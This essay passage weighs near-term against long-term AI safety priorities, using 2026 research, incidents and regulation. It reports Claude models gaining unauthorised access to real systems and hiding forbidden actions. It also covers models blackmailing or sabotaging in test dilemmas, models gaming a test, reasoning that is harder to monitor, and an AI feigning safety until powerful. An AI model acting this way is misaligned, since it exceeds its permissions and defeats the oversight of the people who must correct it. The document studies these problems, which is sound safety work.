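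The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) matches the response to the kind of harm rather than giving a single ranking. Frequent, fast-spreading harms such as fraud need quick containment. Effects that build up slowly, including those on employment, need monitoring and early adjustment. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous abilities before release, set limits in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. This is sensible advice for a government, which can do all three, but it is less helpful to a researcher who must choose one problem to work on or a foundation that can fund only one programme.

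### The case for starting with present systems

Researchers who work on present systems can find out when they are wrong. If they think a training method will make agents more honest, they can try it and measure how often the agents lie. Nobody can yet run that test on a superintelligence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models moved away from trying to reverse-engineer them completely and toward problems on which experiments can show progress. The team still chooses problems that it thinks matter for human-level AI going well.

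Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and this behavior needs to be explained.

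Current AI systems will also help build their successors. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research and development. If a model doing safety research reported false results, its successor might inherit flaws that nobody had noticed.

AI short of superintelligence could also do safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip and tried to raise its safety scores without making it less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of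 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can help fix failures people already know how to measure. But eight hours is not long for a person to develop a training method, and all ten failures already had public tests. Chen and colleagues point out that automated research is more dangerous where people have to judge the result themselves, because they could miss mistakes. Finding out whether a model secretly intends to seek power is that kind of problem.

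The last argument for starting with present systems is that institutions learn from small failures. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after someone misconfigured the test environment. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made within about a month.

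The same post shows the limits of this kind of learning. Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both flaws in earlier reports on its models, but the incidents still happened. Other institutions may not learn of such problems at all. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

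### How far alignment training carries over

Near-term work loses much of its appeal if its methods stop working on stronger systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical person would want, he would probably pick Claude. But he is still very worried about future models.

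The best public evidence on whether alignment training carries over to new situations comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May. The researchers put models in fictional dilemmas where the AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved. Amounts are in millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read.

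| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its ethical reasons | About 30 | About 3% |
| A larger set of such explanations | 85 | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 | About 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, although they looked much less like the test. In the examples the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, whereas in the test it faced the dilemma itself and could act. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader check for bad behaviour. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

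Training directly on dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate audits. This may be worse than no improvement, because the test would no longer warn the company about a problem that remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

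In December, Lindsey gave a gloomier general assessment, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some methods generalized and the most obvious one did not, but it suggests that the successes are still exceptions.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents about their specification, a statement of how the model should behave. Models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Developers can use this to steer what a model learns, but it also means they can't tell from a model's good behaviour in training which values it learned.

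All of this concerns new situations, but the dispute about priorities also depends on whether the methods work on stronger models. Kutasov and colleagues have used their methods on every main Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but they have no systematic evidence about how the results change as models become more capable. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, the problem Christiano worries about most. Chen and colleagues' fixes worked on models 4.7 times larger, but a superintelligence would probably differ from today's models in much more than size.

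At least one safety method is already getting weaker as models improve. Developers often look for bad intentions by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This supports those who expect present methods to fail later. But researchers discovered the weakness by studying present systems, and Anthropic's team is responding by developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

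### Whether near-term work could do harm

Some people worry that smaller, more visible problems will take attention away from larger ones. Only a few thousand people work on the main risks, so losing 500 of them to other problems would matter. Companies have a commercial reason to fix some near-term problems anyway, since customers notice when an agent deletes the wrong file. Few customers would pay to learn whether a future model might seek power.

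This is a good argument against spending charitable money on making agents more reliable, but a weaker one against spending it on protecting incomes or setting up public incident reports, which companies have much less reason to pay for. The argument also assumes a fixed pool of people, but a trade union official who campaigns about AI and jobs probably would not otherwise have worked on superintelligence.

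A more surprising objection is that preventing accidents could make a catastrophe more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, discuss a version by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. If humanity can survive only by banning research that makes AI more capable, people will have to support a ban, and they may not do so until they have seen AI cause serious harm. Safety work that prevents small accidents would then remove the warnings that might persuade them. Sterri and Skjelbred also worry that alignment methods speed up development by making AI more useful and easier to sell. Training on human feedback, for example, helped turn language models into popular products.

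Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest letting some accidents happen and using them to campaign for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to allow serious harm for such an uncertain benefit, and they doubt that the plan would work. Companies could present a small accident as a glitch they had fixed, and a very large one might come too late. There might be no useful accident at all if a dangerous system pretended to be safe until it was powerful enough not to need to.

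Another problem with the objection about lost warnings is that near misses can serve as warnings too. Because Anthropic disclosed its July incidents, the public got a warning without a catastrophe. Near misses probably frighten people less than deaths do, so they might not win support for a ban. But if the goal is to warn people, requiring companies to report near misses is a much better policy than allowing accidents. The worry about faster development is harder to answer, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better usually makes it a better product too.

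Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger about lost jobs to build support for an international ban on advanced AI research. If automation were fast enough, unions and even employers who feared ruin might support the ban. In the short run, this could mean speeding up automation and opposing labour protections, taxes on AI and a basic income, because workers who suffered less might not mobilise. People who worry about lost work want almost exactly the opposite policies.

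Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the strategy carries serious risks. Mass unemployment could leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarians to power and make international agreements harder to reach. Some safety advocates would have to speed up automation while others organised the people who lost their jobs, and the plan could collapse if the public found out. Sterri and Skjelbred also say the strategy needs a sudden shock, because people who lose jobs gradually may blame themselves. But employment data show that job losses so far have been much too limited to count as such a shock.

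The strategy would also fail if AI became dangerous before it had replaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will pay for more powerful models only if earlier ones make money, which requires companies to use them widely. That is plausible, but AI companies can earn a great deal from customers who keep all their staff, and they are already using AI to speed up their own research.

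### Measures that several views support

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* make very different forecasts but agree on a long list of measures. Both would require the leading developers to disclose their safety measures and have independent auditors evaluate systems during and after training. They also support stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical experts in government. Both oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.

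One of their shared forecasts was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 already contradict it. The case for the measures still holds, since audits and disclosure become more useful if AI improves faster than expected.

Supporters of the other views could accept most of the list. Drexler's continual adjustments would need reports of what had gone wrong, and keeping AI out of critical systems would hinder the takeover Karnofsky describes. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for more general agreement. They argue that people need a way of living with AI that leaves them meaningful control over their lives, and that building it requires enough stability between rival countries.

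The shared list of safety priorities does least to address concerns about job loss. If an auditor confirmed that a model was honest, secure and obedient, its customers could replace their staff with more confidence.

### What the rules of 2026 require

In the United States, the main federal commitment to outside audits is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about superintelligence. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules, though Free Press Journal's *US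 President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says it leaves room for federal legislation later.

According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due. The first auditors may therefore start work before they know what standard to apply. They will also need access to the evidence and freedom to publish it. METR had only partial access and freedom when it reviewed Anthropic's research.

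State laws make some safety measures mandatory for AI developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks and incident reports, but it allows 15 days for the reports. It also protects whistleblowers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

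These laws cover much of what the two groups of forecasters agreed on, but they don't keep AI out of critical systems. The duties just described fall on companies that develop AI, and would not stop a power company from letting an AI agent run its grid. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI used in critical infrastructure, including human oversight. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

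None of these duties limits the replacement of workers. The EU's Act comes closest, because it classes AI that employers use to hire, manage or dismiss people as high-risk. An employer that uses AI to choose which accountants to dismiss would have to follow the rules for high-risk AI, but one that dismisses all its accountants and gives their work to AI might not. The Trump administration's 2025 *AI Action Plan* sets up a research hub under the Department of Labor and directs two statistical agencies to study AI's effects on the labour market. Better data would help, but they would not replace the income of workers who lose their jobs.

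### Capable tools without autonomous general systems

Governments could try to prevent superintelligence while keeping most of AI's benefits, rather than choosing between near-term and later dangers. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes that developers build "Tool AI" and stop short of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. A system could have one of these properties fairly safely, or two with more care. For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold can be far better at it than any person and still be fairly safe, because it does nothing else. A general assistant can answer questions on any subject if people decide what to do with the answers.

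The essay would also let developers combine several tools into a larger system that was both general and highly capable, as long as people could monitor and control it. Developers of systems that act by themselves would have to give a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and justify it, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Limits on computing power would help prevent superintelligence. The essay accepts that some cures would take longer to find.

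This is close to Drexler's model, and Wei Dai's objection that someone could connect the parts into an agent applies here too. The essay relies on law, computing limits and mathematical proofs about software to prevent this, though it acknowledges that researchers can currently prove such properties only for short programs. The line would also be hard to draw in late 2026, because companies already sell general-purpose agents that work for hours without supervision.

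Tool AI would still automate a lot of work. A lawyer who directs and approves an AI's drafting stays in control, but the firm may need far fewer lawyers. Specialised robots could take over warehouse work, and perhaps much cleaning and cooking, without being good at anything else. The restriction would mainly protect the parts of jobs that require someone to use their own judgement across many kinds of problem, such as running a department. Whether most jobs disappeared would depend on how much more work people wanted done at lower prices.

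The essay predicts that AI would replace far fewer jobs outright under its plan, but still calls "huge labor displacement" probable over a period of years. It therefore recommends some form of universal basic income or assets, and suggests that governments tax AI companies and put part of the money into a fund that owns shares in those companies and pays dividends to the public.
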